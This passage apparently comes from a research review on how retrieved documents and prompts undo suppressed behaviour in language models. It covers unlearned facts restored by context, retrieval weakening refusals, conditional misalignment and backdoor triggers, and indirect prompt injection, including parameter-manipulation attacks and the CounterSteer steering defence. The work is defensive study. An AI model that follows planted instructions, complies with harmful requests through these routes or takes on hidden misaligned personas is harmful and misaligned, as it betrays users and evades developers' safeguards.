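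The model could be detecting the change to its activations, or it could be reading its own answer and seeing that it makes no sense. To tell these explanations apart, McKenzie and colleagues used prefilling: they took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic answers and gave them to the same model, without steering, as the beginning of its own answer.

The unsteered model restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. On the same questions with steering, it restarted in only 2–3% of cases and improved about half the time. Reading the off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a correction, and steering makes the correction less likely to succeed. (The gap in restarts is probably exaggerated, because the researchers had to choose answers that stayed off topic long enough to copy, which excluded those with early corrections.)

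In the persona formula, text that shows a behaviour is evidence that the behaviour will continue. That seems to fit most of the steered answers here, since over 92% never restarted. But when the question is still in the context, off-topic text can also be evidence that something has gone wrong, and the formula has no term for this.

McKenzie and colleagues then asked why the model stayed on topic after a correction while the vector was still steering it off topic. Text that continued from a steered model's own correction scored 54.5 on average. When the researchers gave the model an on-topic passage of the same length, its steered continuation scored 30.4. With no passage, it scored 8.7. They conclude that recent on-topic text explains only about half of the recovery.

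The other half may be smaller than it looks, because the 447 corrections in this test included only cases where the second attempt scored higher than the first, while the continuations from the on-topic passages included failures. It would be fairer to compare those continuations with all the text that followed a restart, successful or not.

#### The 26 features

McKenzie and colleagues looked for the features behind these corrections by pairing questions with their correct answers, then shuffling the answers so they no longer matched. They found 26 features whose activity differed between the two sets. Setting all 26 to zero during steering cut restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of answers and successful corrections from 3.8% to 2.8%, while first attempts were about as good as before. Setting 26 random features with similar activity to zero didn't reduce corrections, so the effect isn't just a result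 of damaging the model.

These features contribute to corrections, but most restarts happened without them. Some were more active when the answer didn't match the question and others when it did, so together they aren't a simple detector for off-topic text. Their automatically generated labels include "Hesitation and uncertainty markers", which suggests that some have more to do with writing a correction than with triggering one.

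McKenzie and colleagues repeated the test on 20 new questions and report that removing features reduced successful corrections by 30–45%. Removing all 26 features, however, lowered the correction rate from 5.0% to 3.8%, a drop of 24%. With about 240 answers in each condition, that is roughly 12 corrections versus 9, a difference too small to be strong evidence of an effect.

#### A warning against the vector

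Adding a sentence to the prompt had a much larger effect than removing the features. When the researchers told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% of answers and successful corrections from 3.8% to 14.8%. Every other warning they tried also helped in this model, including some that named the subject of the vector and told the model to ignore it. Any priming from the name therefore didn't cancel the benefit, though the most effective warning didn't name the subject.

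Training was less effective. McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on invented answers that went off topic and then recovered. The model restarted more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed.

All of these vectors added an irrelevant subject, and the researchers didn't test vectors meant to make a model safer. If a suppression vector makes answers evasive or odd, the model might also restart and give the answer the vector was supposed to prevent, especially if the system prompt tells it to stay on topic. But a vector that makes the model refuse politely leaves nothing in the text that looks like a mistake.

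## Retrieved documents that bring a suppressed behaviour back

A retrieved document can bring a suppressed behaviour back in at least three ways. It can supply knowledge that training removed, lead a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, or contain a cue that the model has learned to associate with the behaviour. Researchers have studied these effects mostly in models trained to suppress the behaviour. Some experiments add a safety instruction to the prompt, but very few involve steering. Results for one kind of suppression don't carry over to another. A document can undo the removal of a fact by stating it, whereas a steering vector continues to act against the behaviour whatever the document contains.

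### Restoring knowledge that training removed

Developers sometimes use unlearning to remove specific knowledge from a model, such as private data or dangerous technical information. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) argued that unlearning can't control dangerous knowledge by itself. The paper illustrated this with a toy example and ran no experiment. Suppose a model has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. A developer then removes all the model's knowledge of tigers. The model still needs the concepts "big" and "striped" to reason about zebras, so a prompt that defines a tiger as a big striped cat is enough for it to reason about tigers again.

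A better unlearning method wouldn't help, because the context supplies the missing knowledge. The argument applies even to a model that never saw the word "tiger" in training. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also have to filter a model's inputs and outputs. The problem is probably less serious when the context has to supply more knowledge, since one sentence can define a tiger but some subjects would take a textbook to explain.

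*Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026) tested this on Qwen-3-4B, using a benchmark in which the model must forget facts about famous people. The researchers measured how much each model could still recall, first alone and then as an agent with tools. Higher scores mean more recall.

| Unlearning method | Score without tools | Score with tools | Gap to original, without tools | Gap to original, with tools |
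|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.7 | 74.6 | | |
| Gradient ascent | 45.8 | 61.1 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 51.1 | 67.1 | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| Rejection tuning | 42.9 | 67.5 | 14.8 | 7.1 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 44.6 | 68.6 | 13.1 | 6.0 |

With tools, every unlearned model scored higher than the original model did without them. But tools also raised the original model's score by 16.9 points, slightly more than they raised the scores of models unlearned with gradient ascent or direct preference optimisation. For the other two unlearning methods, tools closed about half of the gap between the unlearned model and the original.

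A developer who wants to keep certain facts out of the answers will care more about the scores themselves, and unlearning alone didn't keep those scores low. A second stage of training that covered the model's steps as an agent reduced recall with tools by up to 21.1 points.

*Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) found that some unlearning methods have the opposite problem: they often stop a model from using a forgotten fact even when the prompt states it. The researchers suggest that the penalty on the forbidden answers spreads through the model's representations and also affects how it reads the prompt. They treat this as a defect, because a user who supplies a document wants the model to use it, and they propose a training method that avoids the problem. For a developer who wants the fact to stay suppressed, the defect offers some protection against retrieved text.

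A prompt can also bring back "unlearned" knowledge without containing it. According to *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), unlearning works partly by shifting a model's focus away from the key words in a question. Emphasising those words recovered about twice as much of the knowledge as sampling answers at random, so it must still have been in the model's weights. A retrieved document that repeats the key words might also bring the knowledge back.

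### Harmless documents and harmful requests

Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, but most of it doesn't involve retrieved documents. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested whether models still refuse when they use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system finds relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question. They asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without the five most relevant paragraphs from English Wikipedia, and used the classifier Llama Guard 2 to judge the answers.

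In eight of the eleven models, unsafe answers became much more common with retrieval. The documents were rarely the source of the unsafe answers, because only 5.3% of the document sets contained a harmful answer to the question. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for some of the models.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
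| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Safe documents raised the log odds of an unsafe answer by about 3.3 in Llama-3-8B, 1.2 in GPT-4o and 0.9 in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures resemble the evidence term in the crossover formula but are rougher, because they come from averages over thousands of different questions. An and colleagues also gave the models different instructions with and without documents, and the instruction to answer from the documents could itself have made refusals rarer.

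Gemma-7B seems to be an exception, but An and colleagues think it was just bad at using documents. It refused 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, while no other model refused more than 5%.

An and colleagues read a sample of the cases in which safe documents led to unsafe answers and found two patterns. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use, such as using a passage about police tracking vehicles to advise on evading pursuit. In other cases, it added harmful details from its own knowledge, despite instructions to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that being asked to summarise sources takes the model outside the situations its safety training covered.

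#### Separating the answer from the topic

A document can pass a safety classifier and still contain something useful for a harmful request. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) tested this with tighter controls in *RAG-Safety-Bench*. They wrote harmful questions that Wikipedia can answer and gave five open models one of three sets of documents: documents containing the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, or random harmless articles. They also tested the models without documents. An answer counted as unsafe if at least two of three classifiers flagged it.

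All five models gave the most unsafe answers when the documents contained the answer. When the documents were on the topic but didn't contain the answer, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B were about as safe as without documents, or safer. Phi-4-14B gave slightly more unsafe answers than without documents, and Qwen-2.5-7B gave clearly more. Without documents, Qwen refused one question outright. With documents on the topic, it noted that they didn't contain the answer and then gave one anyway.

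Qwen's extra unsafe answers weren't necessarily accurate. With documents on the topic, the share of its answers that matched the harmful reference answer rose only from 15.9% to 17.3%. When the documents contained the answer, the share was 82.9%.

Random documents made every model safer, so a longer context doesn't by itself explain the results of An and colleagues. But part of that improvement came from the documents lacking the requested information. When Phi received gardening articles with a question about causing fatal accidents, it replied that the documents didn't cover the subject. Without documents, it had refused because the request was harmful. A model that refuses only because it can't find the answer may comply when a document contains it.

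*RAG-Safety-Bench* shows that harmless documents weaken refusals in only some models when the documents don't contain the answer. The claim is also limited because most of the models that An and colleagues tested were older.

#### Pages that argue against the behaviour

A document that warns against a behaviour has the same problem as a warning in the prompt, because it has to mention the behaviour. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) collected 1,405 real web pages related to 320 harmful requests and rated each page from strongly opposing the behaviour to directly enabling it. Eight open models fetched a page and then responded to the request. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

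| Page | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
| None | 1.80 |
| Opposes the behaviour | 2.25 |
| Neutral | 2.71 |
| Enables the behaviour | 2.91 |
| Unrelated to the request | 1.72 |

Pages that opposed the behaviour raised the harmfulness score by 25% compared with no page. This matches the weaker form of the white bear effect. The stronger form would also require opposing pages to raise the score more than neutral ones, but they raised it less. The comparison between opposing and neutral pages was not tightly controlled, because they also differed in length, source and vocabulary.

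The increase compared with having no page was statistically reliable in five of the eight models. It was much smaller in most of the closed models that Nawal and colleagues tested, at 0.07 to 0.09 points in GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, 0.22 in DeepSeek-V3, and 0.39 and 0.61 in two versions of Gemini.

Nawal and colleagues think that a retrieved page on the subject of a request activates related knowledge in the model, whatever stance the page takes. In one example, a model refused to write a bomb threat, but wrote a detailed one when given an emergency page for fire wardens that covered only evacuation and reporting. Harmful details in the responses were often missing from the retrieved pages, and masking the subject's key words restored refusals.

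Some of the unrelated pages were about other crimes, such as making drugs or attacking cash machines, but on average even these didn't make the models more compliant. So a page's relevance to the request seems to matter more than whether the page is harmful in general. As in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, though, some models may have refused because an unrelated page didn't help them answer.

How the page reached the model had a smaller effect. Across all on-topic pages, the average score was 2.66 when the model fetched the page after reading the harmful request, 2.47 when the researchers pasted the same text into the prompt, and 2.44 when the model fetched the page first and received the request in the next turn. Nawal and colleagues suggest that acting on a request makes a model less likely to refuse it afterwards.

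### Whether a safety instruction helps

Every model in the web-page experiment had a system prompt telling it not to give harmful, unethical or illegal answers. That in-context warning didn't prevent the increase, but Nawal and colleagues didn't test the models without it, so they can't show how much it helped.

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared five models without retrieval to agents that searched Wikipedia or the web. Some agents also had a safety prompt that told them to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check their answer afterwards. The table shows refusal rates on two sets of harmful requests, averaged over the five models. Agno and AutoGen are the software frameworks that ran the agents.

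| Requests | Agent | No retrieval | Retrieval | Retrieval and safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | Wikipedia (Agno) | 97% | 80% | 85% |
| XSTest | Web (Agno) | 97% | 78% | 86% |
| XSTest | Web (AutoGen) | 97% | 83% | 87% |
| SafeArena | Wikipedia (Agno) | 84% | 63% | 72% |
| SafeArena | Web (Agno) | 84% | 61% | 70% |
| SafeArena | Web (AutoGen) | 84% | 60% | 75% |

The safety prompt restored between about a third and two thirds of the lost refusals. The average improvement was substantial, though Yu and colleagues are right that such prompts "fail to prevent safety degradation". The improvement was also inconsistent, and with the Wikipedia agent the prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate on XSTest from 85% to 76%.

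Yu and colleagues didn't test the safety prompt without retrieval, so they can't rule out that it makes models more cautious in general, without specifically counteracting the documents. The prompt also doesn't name any particular behaviour, so the test doesn't show whether prohibiting a specific behaviour would work better or would prime it.

In a test with one model, a single retrieved document caused most of the change, and retrieving more documents or more accurate ones made little difference. Yu and colleagues conclude that the presence of retrieved text matters more than its content. The other two studies found that unrelated documents didn't have this effect, at least on average. The agents' instructions to search, fetch and summarise can make a request look like a routine research task, which may explain some of what Yu and colleagues saw.

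### Cues that resemble the training data

A behaviour can also seem to have disappeared when the tests don't contain its trigger. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues studied this in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) using emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice.

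Developers can reduce this effect by mixing harmless examples into the training data or by training the model on harmless examples afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained in these ways passed the usual tests but often gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the bad training data. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned.

| Model and training | Cue in the prompt | Without the cue | With the cue |
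|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, recipes of which 20% were poisonous fish dishes | A fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | A request to answer as a Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | The same | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 harmless examples | The same | Close to 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | A similar teaching purpose | Close to 0% | 7.1% |

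The fish row covers one question, and the other rows average over eight. Harmless training after the insecure code worked much better than mixing the two, but it didn't remove the effect completely.

The experiments most relevant to prohibitions concern inoculation prompting, in which the developer adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look acceptable or expected. The model should then associate the behaviour with that instruction and behave normally without it.

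Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 harmless examples. All 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of its answers when a question asked for that format. The researchers then trained ten models with inoculation, adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They ran further tests on the nine that rarely or never called themselves Hitler without a system prompt.

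When the researchers put the training instruction back into the prompt, the nine models called themselves Hitler almost every time. Similar wording, such as "When roleplaying, be funny!", also brought the persona back, as did the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

Ordinary priming doesn't explain this well, because neither of those instructions mentions Hitler. The models had learned to associate the persona with a certain kind of instruction, and the opposite instruction shares most of the relevant words. Models trained without inoculation showed no consistent response to the same prompts. Among the inoculated models, some never used the persona when told to be funny, while others used it in 90% of answers. When the researchers trained models with a different inoculation prompt, only very similar wording brought back the persona.

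Training a model on answers it wrote itself can reduce the problem. In another test, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for false answers. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, repeating the instruction later made 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. With GPT-4.1's own answers, neither a harmless variation of the instruction nor an opposite version produced any misalignment.

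All these cues were in the system prompt or the user's question. A retrieved document in the same context window could contain similar wording or formatting, but Dubiński and colleagues didn't test that.

#### Training with the cue present

Cues are less of a problem if the developer knows what they are. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained two models to cheat on multiple-choice questions when the prompt hinted at a wrong answer. The hints looked like an expert's opinion, grading code, metadata or a system note, any of which could plausibly appear in retrieved text.

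He and colleagues then trained the models to answer correctly despite the hints. They tested them on new questions and measured how often a hint changed a correct answer to the wrong one it suggested. For GPT-OSS-20B, the rate was 26.1% before any training in cheating and 70.3% after it. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers reduced it to 5.9%, and the researchers' own method reduced it to 2.0%.

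Unlike the harmless chat data in *Conditional misalignment*, this training included the cue, which probably explains much of the difference. This doesn't show that the models would resist a completely new kind of hint. A low cheating rate can also hide damage to the model. After one unlearning method cut Qwen3-4B's rate to 0.6%, the model answered only 0.7% of the hinted questions correctly.

### When the suppression comes from steering

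Steering can suppress knowledge without changing a model's weights. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) tested this on facts about fictional authors that the models had learned in earlier training. They sorted the facts to be forgotten into groups and calculated an average activation for each group. When a user's input is similar enough to one or more groups, the system steers the model away from them. Otherwise, it does not steer the model.

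The steering vector excludes whatever the forgotten material has in common with the material the model should keep. Suppose the average activation is p = (3, 4) for the forgotten material and r = (1, 0) for the material to keep. Subtracting the component of p along r leaves (0, 4). The method rescales this to a typical activation length, say 5, which gives (0, 5), and subtracts a fraction α of it from the current activation. With α = 0.2, the activation (4, 3) becomes (4, 2). The method then restores the original length of 5, which gives about (4.47, 2.24). This changes only the activation's direction and avoids the unusually long activations that ordinary steering can cause.

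Turani and colleagues also tried replacing the vector with an instruction to refuse, added to the prompt for the same questions. In Llama-3.2-1B, with 1% of the facts to forget, the instruction scored 0.13 on a measure of forgetting and the vector scored 0.68. The measure depends on the probability the model still assigns to the correct answer, so it favours a method that changes the model's calculations over one that only asks for a refusal. But the model's text also matched the forgotten answers less closely with the vector (0.50) than with the instruction (0.80), on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

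A retrieved document could weaken this kind of steering in two ways. First, the vector might not activate. If the system checks only the user's question, a vague question might not trigger the vector even though the document contains the forgotten facts. If the system also checks the document, a long text on other subjects could make the input look less similar to the forgotten material. Second, even with the vector active, the model might copy the answer from the document, because making a fact hard to recall doesn't necessarily prevent the model from reading it in the input.

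Steering against cues has had mixed results. In November 2026, researchers steered 16 models to try to switch off backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only in response to a specific trigger. A vector built from general questions worked no better than random vectors, while one built from the trigger worked better. This is a problem for an engineer who doesn't know the trigger, because the more effective vector requires examples that contain it.

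No experiment in this section tested a steered model with documents that mention the suppressed behaviour. The four conditions in *RAG-Safety-Bench* would suit such a test: no documents, documents containing the answer, documents on the topic without the answer, and random documents. Running each condition with no vector, with the suppression vector and with a random vector of the same length would show whether steering still works when the documents are relevant, and whether it stops the model from using what it reads as well as what it recalls from training.

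## Steering the retrieved text itself: the CounterSteer defence

Most of the documents in the previous section supplied information or a cue, but a document can also contain instructions. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or other document, and a model that retrieves it follows them as if they came from the user. For example, a user asks for a summary of their inbox, and one of the emails contains an instruction to send a message to the attacker.

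Developers put tags around retrieved text to mark it as tool output, but models often infer the source of text from its style instead. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained probes to identify which kind of tag surrounds a passage. They used identical web text in every kind of tag so that the probes couldn't learn from its style. When they put user messages inside tool tags, the probes still assigned those messages a 76–88% probability of being user text. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probes gave the planted command the lowest probability of being user text, and 70% of the time when they gave it the highest.

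*CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) describes a defence that steers retrieved text by subtracting a direction from every token of a tool result as the model processes it. This should make the model less likely to treat the text as an instruction.

### Finding the direction

Each model needs its own direction, which Russinovich finds in five steps:

1. Collect episodes that match as closely as possible except in whether the model follows an embedded instruction. The instructions vary in how much authority they claim, in their wording and in what they ask for. In some episodes, the user has authorised the model to obey the document.
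2. At each layer, average the activations over the tokens of the embedded instruction, and take the difference in means between instructions the model followed and those it resisted, after removing differences that come from the particular document.
3. Rank the candidate directions by whether separate parts of the data give similar results, and by whether a direction still works for a level of claimed authority left out of the fit.
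4. Test cause and effect. Subtracting the direction must make the model follow fewer embedded instructions, and adding it must make the model follow more.
5. Refit the best direction on the full set of examples and look for a strength that blocks attacks without stopping the model from acting. A model that no longer makes any tool calls would be safe but useless.

Adding the direction in Llama-3.1-8B raised the success rate of attacks from 13.5% to 55.8%. Four of the five models passed the test both ways. In Gemma-4-31B, every attack already succeeded, so adding the direction couldn't raise the rate.

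The fourth step rejected some directions that had seemed promising. One, which Russinovich calls a "prohibition" direction, clearly separated successful attacks from failed ones, but steering along it hardly changed the success rate (29.9% and 30.3%). As in AxBench, a direction that detects something well may be useless for controlling it.

### What the edit does to keys and values

The edit replaces each activation h in a tool result with

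h′ = ‖h‖·(h − ασd)/‖h − ασd‖

Here d is the direction, with length 1, ‖h‖ is the length of h, σ is the standard deviation of the example activations along d, and α is the strength. As in Turani and colleagues' method, the activation keeps its original length.

Suppose d = (1, 0) and ασ = 8. The activation (8, 6), with length 10, becomes (0, 6) after the subtraction and (0, 10) after rescaling. A harmless token with activation (0, 10) becomes (−8, 10) after the subtraction and about (−6.2, 7.8) after rescaling, so the edit changes harmless tokens too. In practice the edit is large, about 8 standard deviations at three layers of gpt-oss-20b and 12 at three layers of Qwen3-30B.

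CounterSteer edits the document's internal representation as the model processes it, so later tokens can attend only to altered keys and values for the document in the layers above the first edit. In gpt-oss-20b the first edit is at layer 12 of 24, so later tokens can still attend to the document's unaltered keys and values in about half of the layers.

Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, show that changing only the values of tokens can have a large effect. In attention heads where the conflicting instruction has more influence, their method reduces that instruction's values and increases those of the system prompt. Halving a token's value has the same effect on a head's output as halving its attention weight, so a hostile instruction that receives 40% of the attention would contribute only as much as one that receives 20%.

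In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, where the user's message contradicted the system prompt, this raised compliance with the system prompt from 6.6% to 85.6%. Adding a sentence telling the model it must always follow the constraint raised compliance only to 10.8%. The test didn't use retrieved documents, but it shows that changing what attention copies can work much better than emphasizing the instruction.

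CounterSteer also changes the keys, so it can affect where attention goes as well as what attention copies. It treats every token of a tool result in the same way, so it doesn't depend on a detector that could miss an attack. Because it adds no text to the context window, it can't prime the behaviour by naming it. Like all steering, it needs access to the model's activations, and it also needs a record of where each tool result begins and ends. It acts only on tool results, so it has no effect on a hostile web page that a user pastes into their own message.

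### Results on five models

Russinovich tested five open models with 8 to about 106 billion parameters. The first two columns cover single-request attacks that he did not use for fitting or tuning. The next two come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles tasks such as email and banking while its tools return text containing attacks. The last column gives the defended agent's performance without attacks, as a percentage of the undefended agent's.

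| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | AgentDojo, undefended | AgentDojo, defended | Usefulness kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 59–98% | 0–13.5% | 47.5% | 7.9% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 52–100% | 0–17.3% | 48.9% | 7.2% | 94.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87–96% | 0–3.8% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 92.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 81% | 1.9% | 22.2% | 5.6% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21% | 3.8% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 100% |

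The remaining AgentDojo failures in gpt-oss-20b are less worrying than they seem from the total, because all 14 came from tasks in which the user had told the model to follow the instructions in a file. In the other tasks, attacks succeeded in 39% of cases without the defence and in none of 141 cases with it.

The usefulness figure for gpt-oss-20b includes a correction, because the model sometimes wrote unusual space and hyphen characters that made AgentDojo's automatic checks reject correct answers. Without the correction, the defended model kept 85.2% of its usefulness.

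Some of the effect may come from disturbing the retrieved text in any way. On one set of attacks, 2.6% succeeded with the fitted direction and 19.1% with a random direction of the same size. On other data, the attack success rate ranged from 0% to 48% across random directions. Two random directions also reduced usefulness more than the fitted one did, so much of the loss probably comes from the size of the edit.

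### Warnings and delimiters against the same attacks

Developers usually protect a model from retrieved instructions by warning it about them. Microsoft (2025) lists "hardened system prompts" and spotlighting among its defences. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) introduced spotlighting, which marks the retrieved text and adds an instruction not to obey anything inside the marks.

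Russinovich compared CounterSteer with three defences of this kind. One was the simplest form of spotlighting, with a delimiter before and after each tool result. The second was the prompt sandwich, which, as *RAISED* (2026) describes it, adds a message after every tool result to remind the model of the user's task. The third was a reminder from AutoDojo, a benchmark that rewrites its attacks to get past a particular defence. The table shows the results for gpt-oss-20b, along with two filters that use a classifier to remove suspicious text. (The CounterSteer figures come from a separate run, so they differ slightly from those above.)

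| Defence | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | Usefulness kept | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47–49% | 100% | 67.3% |
| Spotlighting with delimiters | 42.0% | 92.5% | 58.5% |
| Prompt sandwich | 31.6% | 88.2% | 48.9% |
| Reminder | 27.3% | 88.7% | 47.3% |
| PromptGuard-2 filter | 20.5% | 100% | 52.7% |
| PIGuard filter | 1.1% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CounterSteer | 9.1% | 90.6% | 17.5% |

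CounterSteer blocked far more attacks than any of the prompts did, and it reduced usefulness by a similar amount. PIGuard blocked even more, but it also deleted 56% of the harmless tool messages.

The prompt sandwich repeats the task without mentioning the attack, whereas spotlighting tells the model not to obey the retrieved text. The sandwich did better here, which would fit priming, but it also has the advantage of coming after the document. Spotlighting stopped 21 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 10 others succeeded only with it. Priming could explain those 10 too, although random variation is at least as likely, since the success rate without any defence ranged from 43% to 49% in repeated runs.

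On Llama-3.1-8B, the sandwich prompt outperformed CounterSteer at blocking attacks, cutting their success rate from 10.0% to 0.6%, compared with 5.0% for CounterSteer. It kept only 73% of the model's usefulness, but this was a loss of just four tasks, because the undefended model could complete only 15 of the 56. Spotlighting raised the attack success rate slightly, to 12.8%.

Other studies have also found warnings unreliable. In *AgentShield* (2026), spotlighting didn't help, or made things worse, in three of four models. *Evaluating the Robustness of Multimodal Agents Against Active Environmental Injection Attacks* (2025) tested phone-operating agents with an instruction to ignore notifications unrelated to their goal. The attack success rate rose for more models than it fell for.

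The comparison with CounterSteer may still be unfair to spotlighting, because delimiters are its weakest form. Hines and colleagues found that a plain warning barely protected GPT-3.5-Turbo, and that adding delimiters halved the attack success rate from about 60%. Datamarking, which puts a special character between all the words of the document, reduced it to 3.1%. Like CounterSteer, datamarking changes the whole document and not only its edges. But the study used models from 2023 or earlier, and its attacks only asked them to reply with a keyword.

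Plain warnings worked much better in another of Russinovich's tests. He took 2,018 emails that had fooled models in a public hacking challenge and gave them to gpt-oss-20b with the challenge's prompts, which contained two warnings against following instructions in emails. On a sample of 256 attacks, removing both warnings raised the attack success rate from 7.0% to 25.4%, while keeping either one held it near 7%. With both warnings in place, CounterSteer reduced the number of successful attacks from 128 in 2,052 attempts to zero. This is some of the best evidence that a warning and a vector work well together against hostile text, although people had written the emails to fool other models.

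A warning about a particular outcome can also be too broad. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a warning, placed after the retrieved text, that tells the model not to reveal the user's private information. The paper notes that this warning is hard to use in a real product because users sometimes want the model to share their data with people they trust.

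### Attacker-chosen values in legitimate calls

CounterSteer works less well when the attacker changes a detail of an action the user requested than when the attacker asks for a new action. Suppose the user asks the model to email a report to a colleague, and a retrieved page supplies a different address. The model calls the email tool as requested but enters the wrong address. Russinovich calls this parameter manipulation. On web pages, the defence reduced the success rate of parameter manipulation from 96% to 13.5% in gpt-oss-20b and from 100% to 17.3% in Qwen3-30B, whereas the success rate of attacks that asked for a new action fell to zero in both models.

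The weakness is clearer in an adaptive search that tried 24 wordings for each of 18 cases. At least one parameter attack succeeded in 13 cases with CounterSteer, and in all 18 with spotlighting or no defence. Individual attempts succeeded 30% of the time with CounterSteer, 60% with spotlighting and 71% with no defence. Attacks that called for a new action succeeded against CounterSteer in only 3 of 18 cases. With SecAlign, a defence that retrains the model, parameter attacks succeeded in 1 of 18 cases, although its training had included similar wordings.

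Russinovich traced the difference to where the model decides. Probes on the planted text barely predicted whether a parameter attack would succeed. They ranked a successful attack above a failed one 53% of the time, where chance is 50%, while probes on the tokens where the model writes the value did so 82–90% of the time. In successful attacks, the model typically quotes the planted sentence in its reasoning and later adopts the value. CounterSteer doesn't steer the quoted copy, because it is part of the model's output. Steering the output as well made no clear difference, with attacks succeeding in 4 of 65 cases instead of 5.

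CounterSteer's effect also depends on how the attack is worded. It cut the success of parameter attacks by 65–79% when they claimed authority, but by only 34% when they gave a bare instruction. This suggests that the vector mainly removes the text's apparent authority. An attack that looks like a plausible correction to an address may not need that authority to succeed.

### How much of the document the model still reads

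If the edit made documents unreadable, the agents couldn't have kept 93–100% of their usefulness on AgentDojo. Russinovich tested reading more directly by putting questions from standard benchmarks inside a steered tool result. With gpt-oss-20b, the scores were:

| Benchmark | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 81.0% | 70.2% |
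| Following instructions (IFEval) | 67.2% | 52.0% |

The arithmetic result means that attention still conveys numbers and the relations between them accurately. The fall on IFEval is partly an intended effect of the defence, since the instructions the model had to follow were in the steered text. The loss on multiple choice is a real drawback. It was 9–12 points, except when the correct answer was the first option, where there was no loss. Some of the errors came from poor comparisons between the later options, and others from the model repeatedly quoting the question without answering. The model apparently understood the questions but had more trouble working with the text.

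Steering also made planted instructions less prominent. In one test, the undefended model quoted them in its reasoning in 7 of 24 cases, while the defended model never did. *Activation Steering for Tool-Poisoning Defense in Language-Model Agents* similarly found that, in Qwen3-8B, a difference-in-means vector often worked by making the attack less noticeable rather than by making the model refuse more.

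The model could still read the instructions, however. When users told gpt-oss-20b to follow the instructions in a file, attacks in that file succeeded 39% of the time with steering and 81% without.

False information can get through for the same reason. AgentDojo's banking tasks include paying a bill that the model retrieves. An attacker can add a false item to the bill without making it look like an instruction, and a model that can still read the bill can pay for that item. Adaptive attacks on the banking tasks succeeded 46% of the time against CounterSteer, down from 85% without it.
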